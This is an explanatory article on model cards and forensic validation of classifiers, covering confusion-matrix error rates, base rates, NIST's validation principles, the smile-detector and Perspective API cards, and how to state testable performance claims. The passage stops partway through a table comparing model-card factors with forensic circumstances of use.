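# Model cards as a template for evaluating forensic and other high-stakes classifiers

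## Classifiers, error rates and what validation means in forensic science

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and records what the model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it performed for different groups of people and under different conditions. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and intended each card to be one or two pages long. They had in mind models that affect people's lives in law enforcement, medicine, employment and education, and they named criminal risk assessment and criminal DNA analysis among the suitable uses. Forensic laboratories have an older practice with much the same purpose, called validation. Both depend on a few ideas about how a procedure that sorts cases can go wrong.

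### From score to decision

A classifier is any procedure that assigns a case to a category, or gives it a score that someone uses to categorize it. In forensic work the categories are often "same source" and "different source", as when deciding whether a particular finger left a print or whether a face on camera belongs to the person in a photograph.

The procedure can be a program or a person. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published primers for judges and lawyers. One of them lists the common forensic algorithms, which grade the quality of a sample, extract its features, search a database or compare one item with another. A human examiner can do nearly all of this, with the same limitations, but searching a large database is often beyond a human. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) works on forensic standards in the United States.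 In its *Human Factors in Validation and Performance Testing of Forensic Science* (2020), a committee of behavioural scientists treats the examiner as a "black box". Researchers give the examiner pairs of items whose true source they know, and count the right and wrong answers without asking how the examiner reached them. The same arithmetic therefore works for a fingerprint examiner and a neural network.

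Most automated classifiers produce a number before a decision. A face recognition system compares two images and returns a similarity score, and the operator has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a table of the London force's street deployments, gives a threshold of 0.64 for a session in Ilford on 6 January. The cameras saw an estimated 18,285 faces, the watchlist held 16,843 entries, and the system raised 12 alerts, all of which the police recorded as true. The 0.64 is a point on the software's own scale, not a 64% chance that two faces belong to the same person.

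Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches. The right threshold depends on the algorithm's purpose. NIST explains that developers may tune a screening algorithm to catch every possible candidate and a confirmation algorithm to limit false positives, and that a laboratory may run one after the other. Human examiners also have thresholds, though nobody records them as numbers. OSAC warns that examiners who know they are being tested may shift their thresholds, consciously or not, so error rates from an open test may differ from those in ordinary casework.

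### The confusion matrix and its four rates

Testing a two-way classifier requires cases whose true answer somebody already knows, which researchers call ground truth. Each test case then ends up in one of four cells:

- true positive (TP): the tool reports a match and there is one;
- false positive (FP): the tool reports a match and there is none;
- false negative (FN): the tool reports no match and there is one;
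- true negative (TN): the tool reports no match and there is none.

The two-by-two table of these counts is called the confusion matrix. NIST gives an example with 190 known positive cases and 190 known negative ones. The method finds 186 of the positives and misses 4, and it clears 189 of the negatives and wrongly flags 1. These counts give four error rates, each with a different denominator.

| Rate | What it measures | Formula | In NIST's example |
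|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of truly negative cases that the tool calls positive | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/190 = 0.5% |
| False negative rate | Share of truly positive cases that the tool calls negative | FN / (FN + TP) | 4/190 = 2.1% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the tool's positive results that are wrong | FP / (FP + TP) | 1/187 = 0.5% |
| False omission rate | Share of the tool's negative results that are wrong | FN / (FN + TN) | 4/193 = 2.1% |

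The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the tool labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it labels negative. The false discovery rate is the share of the tool's positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Someone the tool has flagged cares about the false discovery rate, which is the rate that readers of test reports most often have to work out for themselves.

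False positive and false negative rates are also described in other terms. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Forensic examiners speak of false inclusions and false exclusions. Statisticians speak of Type 1 and Type 2 errors, but OSAC advises against these terms in forensic science because their meaning depends on which hypothesis a discipline starts from, and glass examiners start from the opposite hypothesis to most other forensic examiners.

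Which error matters more depends on a person's relation to the system. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of surveillance, the people running the system may want few false negatives, while the people being watched want few false positives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers list all four rates and explain which ones they prioritized and why.

All of this assumes a tool with two possible answers. Many examiners can also answer "inconclusive", and the error rates then depend on how the researcher counts those answers.

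### Why the base rate matters

In NIST's example, the false discovery rate is almost equal to the false positive rate. This is because the test happened to use equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which is rare in real searches.

Suppose a tool with a 1% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate makes 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 are true matches. It finds 95 of the true matches and wrongly reports a match in 99 of the other 9,900 comparisons.

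| | True match | No true match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a match | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Tool reports no match | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 194 reported matches, 99 are wrong, so the tool's false discovery rate is 51% even though its false positive rate is 1%. Only 5 of its 9,806 negative results are wrong, or about 0.05%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of truly positive cases among those the tool is used on. Here it is 1%, so negative cases outnumber positive ones by 99 to 1, and the small fraction of negatives wrongly reported as matches is about as many cases as the positives correctly reported. If the tool's error rates stayed the same but the base rate were 50%, 10,000 cases would produce 4,750 true and 50 false matches, and about 1% of reported matches would be wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were truly positive, about 91%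 of reported matches would be wrong.

The relation is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$\frac{TP}{FP} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} \times \frac{1 - \text{false negative rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example this is 1/99 × 95, or 95 true matches for every 99 false ones. The last fraction, 95, is a likelihood ratio, which means that a reported match is 95 times as probable when the two items really match as when they do not. This is strong evidence, but it multiplies odds that started at 99 to 1 against. Concluding from the ratio alone that the suspect is 95 times as likely to be guilty as innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy.

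*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states the rule in general form: when the base rate is far below the false positive rate, most of the people a system flags are innocent, even if the false positive rate is small. The paper applies this to an old dispute between two forensic statisticians about DNA databases. Stockmarr held that finding a suspect by searching a database weakens the evidence, while Balding held that the likelihood ratio keeps its weight. According to the paper, the answer depends on the expected number of false matches, which is roughly the number of people searched multiplied by the false positive rate. A match remains strong evidence when that number is far below one, as in forensic DNA work, but the base rate dominates when it is far above one, as in the example above, where it is about 99.

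Two police operations in London had nearly the same false positive rate but very different proportions of wrong alerts. Metropolitan Police figures in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* give a false positive rate of 0.0003% across more than three million faces, or about ten false alerts. The deployments led to 962 arrests over the same year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest began with a correct alert, about 1% of alerts were wrong, and probably fewer, since some correct alerts lead to no arrest. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a pilot at railway stations. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that the pilot's only alert was false. One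 false alert in 330,000 faces is also a rate of 0.0003%.

A single alert is far too few to estimate a false discovery rate, and the station figures do not show whether the system was at fault. It may have missed someone on the watchlist, or nobody on the watchlist may have passed the cameras. Measuring the false negative rate requires a test with known faces, because nobody knows who walked past undetected in a street deployment.

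The base rate also makes overall accuracy, the most popular summary, misleading. The tool in the worked example gives the right answer in 9,896 of 10,000 comparisons, just under 99%. A tool that always reported "no match" would score exactly 99% and would be useless. OSAC therefore advises researchers against claims such as "examiners were 98% accurate". In its extreme example, ten examiners each judge ten same-source pairs and make no mistakes. A researcher might report 100% accuracy and a false inclusion rate of zero, but a false inclusion was impossible because the test contained no different-source pairs.

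### What validation means

Error rates alone do not determine whether a laboratory should use a tool, and courts have had trouble with that question. In its guidance on validation, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator quotes the judge in *R v Sean Hoey*, who was quoting a parliamentary committee. The committee called the lack of any agreed protocol for validating techniques before they reached court "entirely unsatisfactory", because judges cannot easily determine scientific validity without help from scientists.

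The usual reference point is ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, which most accredited forensic laboratories in the United States follow. The standard defines validation in terms of verification. OSAC's glossary entry *Verification* reproduces its definition of verification as the "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". *Validation*, another OSAC entry, gives its definition of validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use".

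The second layer matters most, because a laboratory could verify a method by setting an easy requirement and meeting it. To validate the method, it must also show that the requirement suits the intended use. The standard's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that a laboratory may also validate for human serum. Validating it for water does not validate it for serum. Similarly, a requirement that a face-matching tool have a "false positive rate below 1%" may be adequate for comparing two photographs when other evidence already points to the suspect, but in a search through 10,000 faces it permits about a hundred false matches.

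(Laboratories also use "verification" in a narrower sense. In NIST's *Method Validation and Method Verification* the word means a check that a method which somebody else has already validated performs as expected in new hands, with no modification.)

*Validation in Forensic Science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2025, NIST IR 8589) divides validation under the standard into three elements.

The laboratory states what the method is for, the circumstances it will cover, and the criteria it has to meet. The criteria may include accuracy and repeatability, with a stated level of confidence, and practical matters such as speed or safety.

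**Performance characterization.** The laboratory tests the method within that scope. Its description of the method's performance must include a measurement of every relevant characteristic and the uncertainty of each measurement.

People decide whether to accept a method at two levels. An administrator reviews the performance data and authorizes the method for a defined scope. An analyst then decides whether the authorized method is acceptable for the particular item being examined and what limitations apply.

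The split in the third element explains why Swofford and colleagues are wary of the word "validated". The word usually means that an administrator has authorized the method, but a listener may take it to mean that the method works on the evidence at hand. Whether it does depends on whether anyone has tested it on similar evidence. Laboratories also have different requirements and skills, so two of them can properly reach opposite decisions about whether to authorize the same method.

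The standard requires laboratories to determine how their methods perform but, according to NIST's *Measurement Uncertainty, Frequency Data, and Error Rates*, does not require them to calculate an error rate. Accreditation under the standard also does not guarantee valid results. Critics complain that assessors check whether an organization does what it promised to do, rather than whether its product is fit for purpose.

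### The five principles of NIST IR 8589

Swofford and colleagues published their report in December 2025 to fill some of that gap. They use "circumstance of use" for any condition that may affect how a method performs, and distinguish two kinds. An *evidentiary circumstance* is the type, quality or condition of the material, such as a partial fingerprint, a degraded DNA sample or a blurred video frame. An *implementation condition* concerns how a laboratory applies the method, including its staff and their training, its premises and its equipment. The five principles are as follows.

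1. **Validation is ongoing.** Laboratories should reassess the scope, the performance data and the decision as data accumulate and as the evidence changes. 3D-printed guns and new psychoactive drugs did not exist when laboratories first validated many of their methods, and software changes with every update.
2. **The data should let a user tell circumstances apart.** The report suggests a table with one row per test, which sets the type, quality and condition of the material beside the method's output. Anyone can then regroup the results later to suit a new question.
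3. **The data should cover the range of intended use.** Few laboratories can test everything alone, so they may draw on data from developers and other laboratories, provided that results there predict results here. Estimating performance for a circumstance that lies between two tested ones can be reasonable. Estimating it beyond the hardest tested one often is not, since performance is likely to be worse out there.
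4. **Performance characterizations should be comprehensive.** They should include every characteristic that bears on the method's effectiveness, with uncertainties. One false positive in 190 trials gives a rate of 0.5%, but with a single error to go on, the true rate could be several times higher.
5. **Suitability is a question for each analysis.** The analyst should convey the method's performance alongside the result, both in general and for circumstances close to those of the case, together with the underlying data and any limitations.

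The second and fifth principles rest on the fact that when performance varies with the circumstances, a pooled figure can mislead about any one of them. Imagine a test with 2,000 different-source pairs of fingerprints, 1,800 clear and 200 smudged. The examiners make 9 false matches on the clear pairs, a rate of 0.5%, and 20 on the smudged pairs, a rate of 10%. The pooled rate is 29 in 2,000, or 1.45%, which understates the risk for a smudged print about sevenfold and overstates it for a clear print almost threefold. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of pairs. With equal numbers of clear and smudged pairs, it would have been 5.25% at the same error rates for each type. NIST writes in its primer for courts that an average error rate is "seldom correct for any single situation".

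One acknowledged limit of the principles is that they give guidance on collecting and using data but no numbers, such as a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate. They leave acceptance criteria to each discipline's standards and to the laboratories. A laboratory could follow all five principles carefully and still accept a poor method, though it would have to do so with its own data in front of it.

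### Two traditions, one question

Model cards and forensic validation developed separately. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in response to commercial systems such as face analysis software that was released without documentation and made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Forensic validation came out of measurement science and laboratory accreditation. Both are meant to show how well a tool performs a stated task on cases like the ones it will meet, and both require more than a single average. Mitchell and colleagues want results for each relevant "factor", meaning groups of people, instruments and environments, while Swofford and colleagues want them for each circumstance of use. Both lists include instruments and environments, under different names, but only the model card includes groups of people. The forensic glossary covers materials, staff, premises and equipment,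 and leaves out the sex, age or skin type of the person under examination, which may well affect a face-matching tool's error rates. The model card, in turn, discloses performance but has no place for the decision to accept the tool, let alone an analyst's decision about one item in one case. Swofford and colleagues call for standardized templates for validation plans, reports and data, but their report does not supply them.

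## The original model card, field by field

When Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper, prospective users of a trained model had almost no way to find out beforehand where it would fail. Failures came to light when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and went on to test such systems with other researchers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports that three commercial programs that classify faces by gender made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

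### Where the format came from

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet with every component, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need one even for a capacitor, because real capacitors depart from the textbook ideal in ways that ruin some circuits and make no difference to others. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, with questions about why someone collected the data, what it contains, how people labelled it and who maintains it. Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper, and the two documents are companions, with the datasheet covering the data that goes into a model and the card covering how the finished model performs. Gebru and colleagues oppose filling in datasheets automatically, because they want a dataset's creators to think about their choices while answering. They also warn that a datasheet doesn't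 prove what a dataset contains, and the same limit applies to a model card.

Medicine already had a checklist for prediction models. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, usually called TRIPOD, set out 22 items that every study of such a model should report. Earlier reviews had covered 47 reports on cancer models, 39 on diabetes models and 71 from leading general medical journals, and all three found the reporting poor. TRIPOD is stricter than the model card in one way. It requires the full model, down to every coefficient, so that other researchers can run it on their own patients, whereas Mitchell and colleagues let companies keep proprietary details to themselves. Collins and colleagues add that their checklist does not measure a model's quality, and a bad model can be reported perfectly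 well. (The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, with 27 items, replaced the checklist in 2024.)

Breaking results down by group has a precedent in drug regulation. Mitchell and colleagues mention drugs that led to overdoses in women after trials with only male participants. *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), a rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), requires companies to present safety and effectiveness data by gender, age and race. According to the US health department's *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements Jan 2025 update* (2025), the FDA may refuse to file an application that lacks a proper analysis by sex. The model card was a voluntary proposal with no such sanction. The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials points out that the drug rule requires companies to report results for these groups but not to enrol them in the trial. A company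 with only a dozen elderly patients in its trial could therefore comply by reporting a figure too uncertain to use. A model card has the same weakness if the test data contain few people from a group.

### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts for each section and expect developers to adapt them.

| Section | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training methods, further reading, citation, licence, contact address |
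| Intended use | Primary uses, primary users, out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Factors likely to affect performance, and factors the developer reports on |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
| Training data | The same information if possible, or at least the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
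| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks and harms, worrying uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Further tests needed, missing groups, ideal test data, advice to users |

The *Model details* section identifies what the developer tested. The version number is the most important entry, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the results apply to the software in use today. The section also lists the developer's name, partly so that readers can consider conflicts of interest.

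The developer can define the *intended use* broadly or narrowly. Mitchell and colleagues contrast a model for recognizing plants worldwide with one for plants in the Pacific Northwest. An error rate measured for the second would be of little use to a botanist in Kenya. Under out-of-scope uses, which serve the same purpose as a warning label on a toy, the developer names the mistakes users are likely to make, such as applying a text model to passages of under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Without this section, a reader would not know what task the card's performance figures apply to.

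Under *factors*, the developer lists every group, instrument and environment that could foreseeably change the model's performance, and explains how they identified them. A second list contains the factors for which the card gives results. If the lists differ, the developer explains why. For instance, skin type matters to face detection, but a developer may have no test images labelled with it. The difference between the lists is probably the most useful information on the card, because a reader with only the second list cannot distinguish a factor that has no effect from one that nobody tested.

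Race and gender raise a further difficulty because someone has to decide who belongs to which group. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as another person's perception.

The *metrics* section gives the chosen measures, the decision threshold and the reasons for both. The reasons matter because a developer who tries enough measures will usually find a flattering one. Without the threshold, nobody can reproduce the error rates or compare them with another tool's. Mitchell and colleagues would like digital cards to have a slider that lets readers move the threshold and see the error rates change. For tools that produce a score but no decision, such as criminal risk assessments, they suggest comparing the average and spread of scores across groups.

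*Evaluation data* means the test set, and the reader needs to know how hard it was. Preprocessing can unintentionally make a test easier. If a developer runs face-detection software on a set of photographs and drops those where it finds no face, the darkest and blurriest pictures disappear and the error rate falls. Mitchell and colleagues prefer public test sets, which allow outsiders to repeat the test. They also suggest using two test sets. For a model meant for one workplace, the first would match the staff, and the second would contain people the model is likely to misclassify, such as children and the elderly.

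The template's requirements for *training data* are its weakest, and it acknowledges that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice". A developer who cannot disclose the data should at least give the proportions of different groups in it. Without knowing the training data, a reader cannot check whether it overlaps with the test data. Overlap matters because models do better on examples they have already seen, and Collins and colleagues warn that testing on the development data tends to give an optimistic result.

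The *Quantitative analyses* section reports results for each factor alone (unitary results) and then for combinations of factors (intersectional results), with confidence intervals where possible. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done this because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Hiring figures by sex alone or race alone would have looked acceptable, and only figures combining the two would have shown that Black women had no chance of a job.

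Reporting results for combinations of groups requires a large test set, however. A test of 1,000 faces split by two sexes, four age bands and six skin types has 48 cells, with an average of about 21 faces in each. That may be one reason developers so often skip the breakdown. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, written for a website where developers share models, still recommends breaking results down by group, but notes that developers most commonly use the section to report aggregate performance.

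The *Ethical considerations* section covers the use of sensitive data, possible effects on health or safety, and the steps the developer took to reduce risks. Developers who cannot estimate a harm should record that they considered it and that it remains unknown. Measurements cannot replace this section, because an accurate model can still serve a purpose that people have good reason to object to. Hugging Face assigns the discussion of bias and risk to a "sociotechnic", who might be a lawyer, an ethicist or a rights advocate, and leaves the test results to the programmer.

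The *Caveats and recommendations* field covers anything the other fields leave out, including groups missing from the test and the test the developer would have liked to run. Outsiders could infer some of these gaps from the rest of the card, but the developer usually knows about them already.

### The smile detector

The first example card describes a neural network that classifies faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built it in 2018. They intended it for drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, finding photographs of smiling people in a collection and describing images to blind people. They ruled out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only how a face looked, not what the person felt.

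The training and test photographs came from separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The card lists eight factors that could matter: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. It has results only for gender and age, since no public set of smiling faces had labels for the others. Annotators guessed both from appearance, choosing between two values for each (male or female, young or old). The developers acknowledge under caveats that the results do not cover skin type, a known source of unequal errors. Readers therefore cannot use the card to answer the question that Buolamwini's experience had raised.

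All the results use a threshold of 0.5. The developers chose it because it puts all four error rates in the same range, between 4% and 14%. That reason has little to do with the intended uses. A few wrongly detected smiles may matter more to a blind person relying on a description than to someone sorting holiday photographs.

Each rate has a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much the figure might change with a different sample of photographs. The developers calculated the intervals by bootstrap resampling. This usually means drawing photographs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recalculating the error rate. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

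The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so the program was unusually often wrong when it detected a smile on an older man. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the program missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training with pictures of older men.

That may be the right remedy, but a high false discovery rate can also come from a low base rate. If the program wrongly reported a smile on 5% of unsmiling faces and missed 10% of real smiles in every group, about 5% of its reported smiles would be wrong in a group where half the people are smiling, and about 14% in a group where a quarter are. Older men may simply smile less in celebrity photographs. The card doesn't give the number of smiling faces in each group, so a reader has to compare the other error rates to see which explanation fits. The card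 also wrongly defines the false discovery rate as a share of the "not smiling" predictions instead of the "smiling" ones.

### The toxicity scorer

The second card covers the Perspective API, which was already in public use. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free online service that scores comments from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find them toxic. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The intended uses on the card include helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments. The card excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals.

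Early versions could rate harmless text as toxic. In a 2019 presentation, Jigsaw showed that a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the model had learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the affected words. This reduced the bias and left the model's general performance almost unchanged.

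To measure the fault, Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am X", which is harmless, and "I hate all X", which is toxic, and replaced X with about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The model card uses a version of this test that also combines identity terms. Templates are useful here because real comments mentioning some groups are disproportionately hostile, while templates put every term in the same mix of harmless and toxic sentences. As the card's writers acknowledge, the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

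The card's metric is the pinned AUC. The ordinary AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calculating it separately for each group can miss a bias entirely. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing the word "short" too high. Among those comments, the toxic ones still score above the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The bias appears only when harmless comments about short people are compared with toxic comments about everybody else.

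The pinned version forces that competition. For each term *t*, the researcher mixes equal numbers of comments containing the term ($D_t$) and comments from the whole test set ($D$), and calculates the AUC of the mixture:

$$pAUC_t = AUC\big(s(D_t) + s(D)\big), \quad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|$$

Here *s* stands for taking a sample. In the imagined case, "short" gets 0.79 and the other two terms get 0.84.

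The card compares version 1 of the classifier with version 5, which was the latest at the time. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 performed much more evenly. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures from the original template test for version 1 and the slightly later version 6.

| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
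|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Borkan and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, wrote their paper mainly to warn people against using pinned AUC. They removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set without changing the model, and version 1's pinned AUC for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as though the model had become less biased. The metric works only when every group has the same proportion of toxic comments, which is true of the templates but seldom of real data. This criticism therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison on the card, but the card's figures are not comparable with pinned AUCs from real comments.

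The toxicity card reports AUC, which does not depend on a threshold and so gives no false positive rate. A website owner who plans to hide every comment scoring above 0.8 therefore cannot estimate how many harmless ones they would hide. The card also uses identity terms to test comments about certain groups, so it does not show how the tool treats comments written by members of those groups. Later researchers found that the tool disproportionately flagged African-American English, which a test built on identity terms was unlikely to detect.

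### What became of the Perspective API

Perspective came to be used for much more than filtering comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day. Social scientists used it to measure online abuse, and AI developers used it both to remove toxic text from training data and to evaluate the finished language models. The card described the intended use as "a wide range of use cases", which was too vague to rule out any of these uses.

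The main lesson Mitchell and colleagues drew from their toxicity example was that a card needs updating with every release. Jigsaw published model cards, but according to Hartmann and colleagues it retrained the model without a proper change log and gave users no way to request a fixed version. In 2023 other researchers used a newer version of Jigsaw's tool to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of test prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A researcher using the tool's scores could therefore read an accurate model card and still not know whether it described the version that had produced them.

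Hartmann and colleagues also report that the tool read only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. They concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw was unusually open about them, and that closed competitors may be no better.

The service will end on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with switching to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but after the shutdown nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to run a new test.

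### The limits the authors conceded

Mitchell and colleagues thought the format was general enough for systems with much higher stakes than their two examples, including tools for criminal risk assessment, criminal DNA analysis, deciding government benefits and evaluating employees. They did not try it on any of these. An error by the smile detector, one of their two examples, would only spoil a cartoon, and its developers had no reason to withhold the results.

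"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, normally the developer. The toxicity card is an encouraging case, since Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw co-wrote the paper and the card shows her team's first version doing badly. But by then the team had a better version to show beside it. A company with only the bad version has much less reason to publish such results, and the template does not compel it to.

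Mitchell and colleagues also doubted that anyone could standardize cards enough, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. A developer can fill in all nine sections truthfully and still choose an easy test set or leave out the group with the worst results. They therefore called the card one transparency tool among many and recommended using it alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (in which people try to make the model fail) and better ways for users to report problems. They left the study of how different readers would interpret a card to future research.

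## Stating the claim and choosing the populations and conditions to report

Nobody can test a claim that a tool is "99% accurate" without knowing what the tool was doing, on what material and for whom. The intended-use section of a model card should specify these before testing starts. Developers often leave this section vague, as Jigsaw did with its "wide range of use cases", which makes their claims hard to disprove.

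### From advertisement to testable claim

Workado, a US company, sold a program for detecting AI-written text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text from generative AI programs". In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported, because independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. It also alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. According to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the allegations included that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado never tested the program on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers usually submitted.

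Even the 53% is ambiguous. The FTC calls it an accuracy rate and compares it to a coin toss, while Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written text that the program caught. A detector that catches 53% of 1,000 AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 human ones is right 76% of the time, and about 98% of the texts it flags are AI-written. If it wrongly flagged 53% of the human texts instead, it would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

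A testable claim settles nine points, and Workado's settled about half of them.

| Element | What it settles | In Workado's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which release the figures describe | Not stated |
| Task | What the tool decides | Whether a person or an AI wrote a text |
| Input | What material goes in | "All types of text" |
| User | Who acts on the result, and how | Not stated |
| Population | Whose cases the tool will meet | Not stated |
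| Conditions | What state the material is in | Output of programs such as ChatGPT and Claude |
| Threshold | What score counts as a positive result | Not stated |
| Metric | Which errors count | Accuracy |
| Required bound | How good is good enough | Over 98% |

A full version might read as follows (the details are invented):

> An editor at a marketing agency uses version 2.1 of the detector to check whether an AI wrote most of a draft. The drafts are English blog posts and product descriptions of 300 to 1,500 words, pasted in as plain text. The agency's freelance writers include native and non-native speakers of English. The AI-written drafts come from three named models, and a person has lightly edited half of them. At a threshold of 0.90, the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of human drafts from each group of writers and misses at most 20% of AI-written drafts. Both limits apply to the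 upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

A tester could show this claim to be false. Applying the limits to the upper end of the interval prevents a developer from passing a very small test by luck.

The limits should depend on how the detector's results will be used. If 50 of every 1,000 drafts are AI-written, a detector performing exactly at these limits flags 40 of them, along with nine or ten of the 950 human drafts. About one in five flagged writers is then innocent. That may be acceptable if the editor only asks the writer a question, but not if the agency cancels the contract.

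The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. When the company makes any claim about a detector's effectiveness, it must already have competent and reliable evidence for the claim, and it must keep that evidence.

### Leads and evidence

The user's next step matters just as much in policing. In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother (2026), who works on face recognition tests at NIST, distinguishes two ways of running a face search. In an investigation, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces in the database, and a person reviews them. In "lights out" identification, such as at an aircraft boarding gate, the system accepts a candidate who scores above the threshold, usually without human review.

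The two uses need different claims. A search that always returns eight candidates will return eight wrong people when the wanted person is not in the database, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this mode at 100%. A developer can still claim that the right person, if enrolled, appears among the top eight in a given share of searches. Any claim about false identifications has to cover the algorithm and the reviewer together. The reviewer's job is difficult because the software selects the closest lookalikes from what may be millions of faces, and Grother warns that people are poor at comparing faces they do not know.

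Some tools produce numbers that are used as evidence in court, such as software that calculates a likelihood ratio from a DNA mixture. An investigator can drop a bad lead after checking an alibi, but a jury may have no independent way to check the number. The claim therefore has to cover how reliable the number is for samples like the one in the case, and an average over easier samples is not enough.

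A tool meant for one role can easily end up being used in the other. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face searches wrongly matched them to suspects. A card that limits a tool to "investigative use" leaves a detective to decide whether an arrest is part of an investigation. It is better to state explicitly that a candidate from a search is not an identification and is not sufficient grounds for arrest. This gives a supervisor or a defence lawyer a specific sentence to cite, though it doesn't prevent misuse.

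Technical exclusions also need to be explicit, because software will usually return a score even for unsuitable material. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the same entry to direct users to a more suitable tool, if there is one.

### Three kinds of factor

Once the developer has specified a population and conditions in the claim, they have to work out which features of each could change the error rates. The three kinds of factor in a model card overlap with the two kinds of circumstance that Swofford and colleagues distinguish. One of the three kinds, instrumentation, includes a device's settings as well as the device itself.

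| Model card factor | Forensic circumstance of use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | No explicit counterpart | Age of the person in a photograph |
| Instrumentation | Evidentiary circumstance if the device was someone else's, implementation condition if it is the laboratory's | A shop's security camera; the laboratory's DNA analyser |
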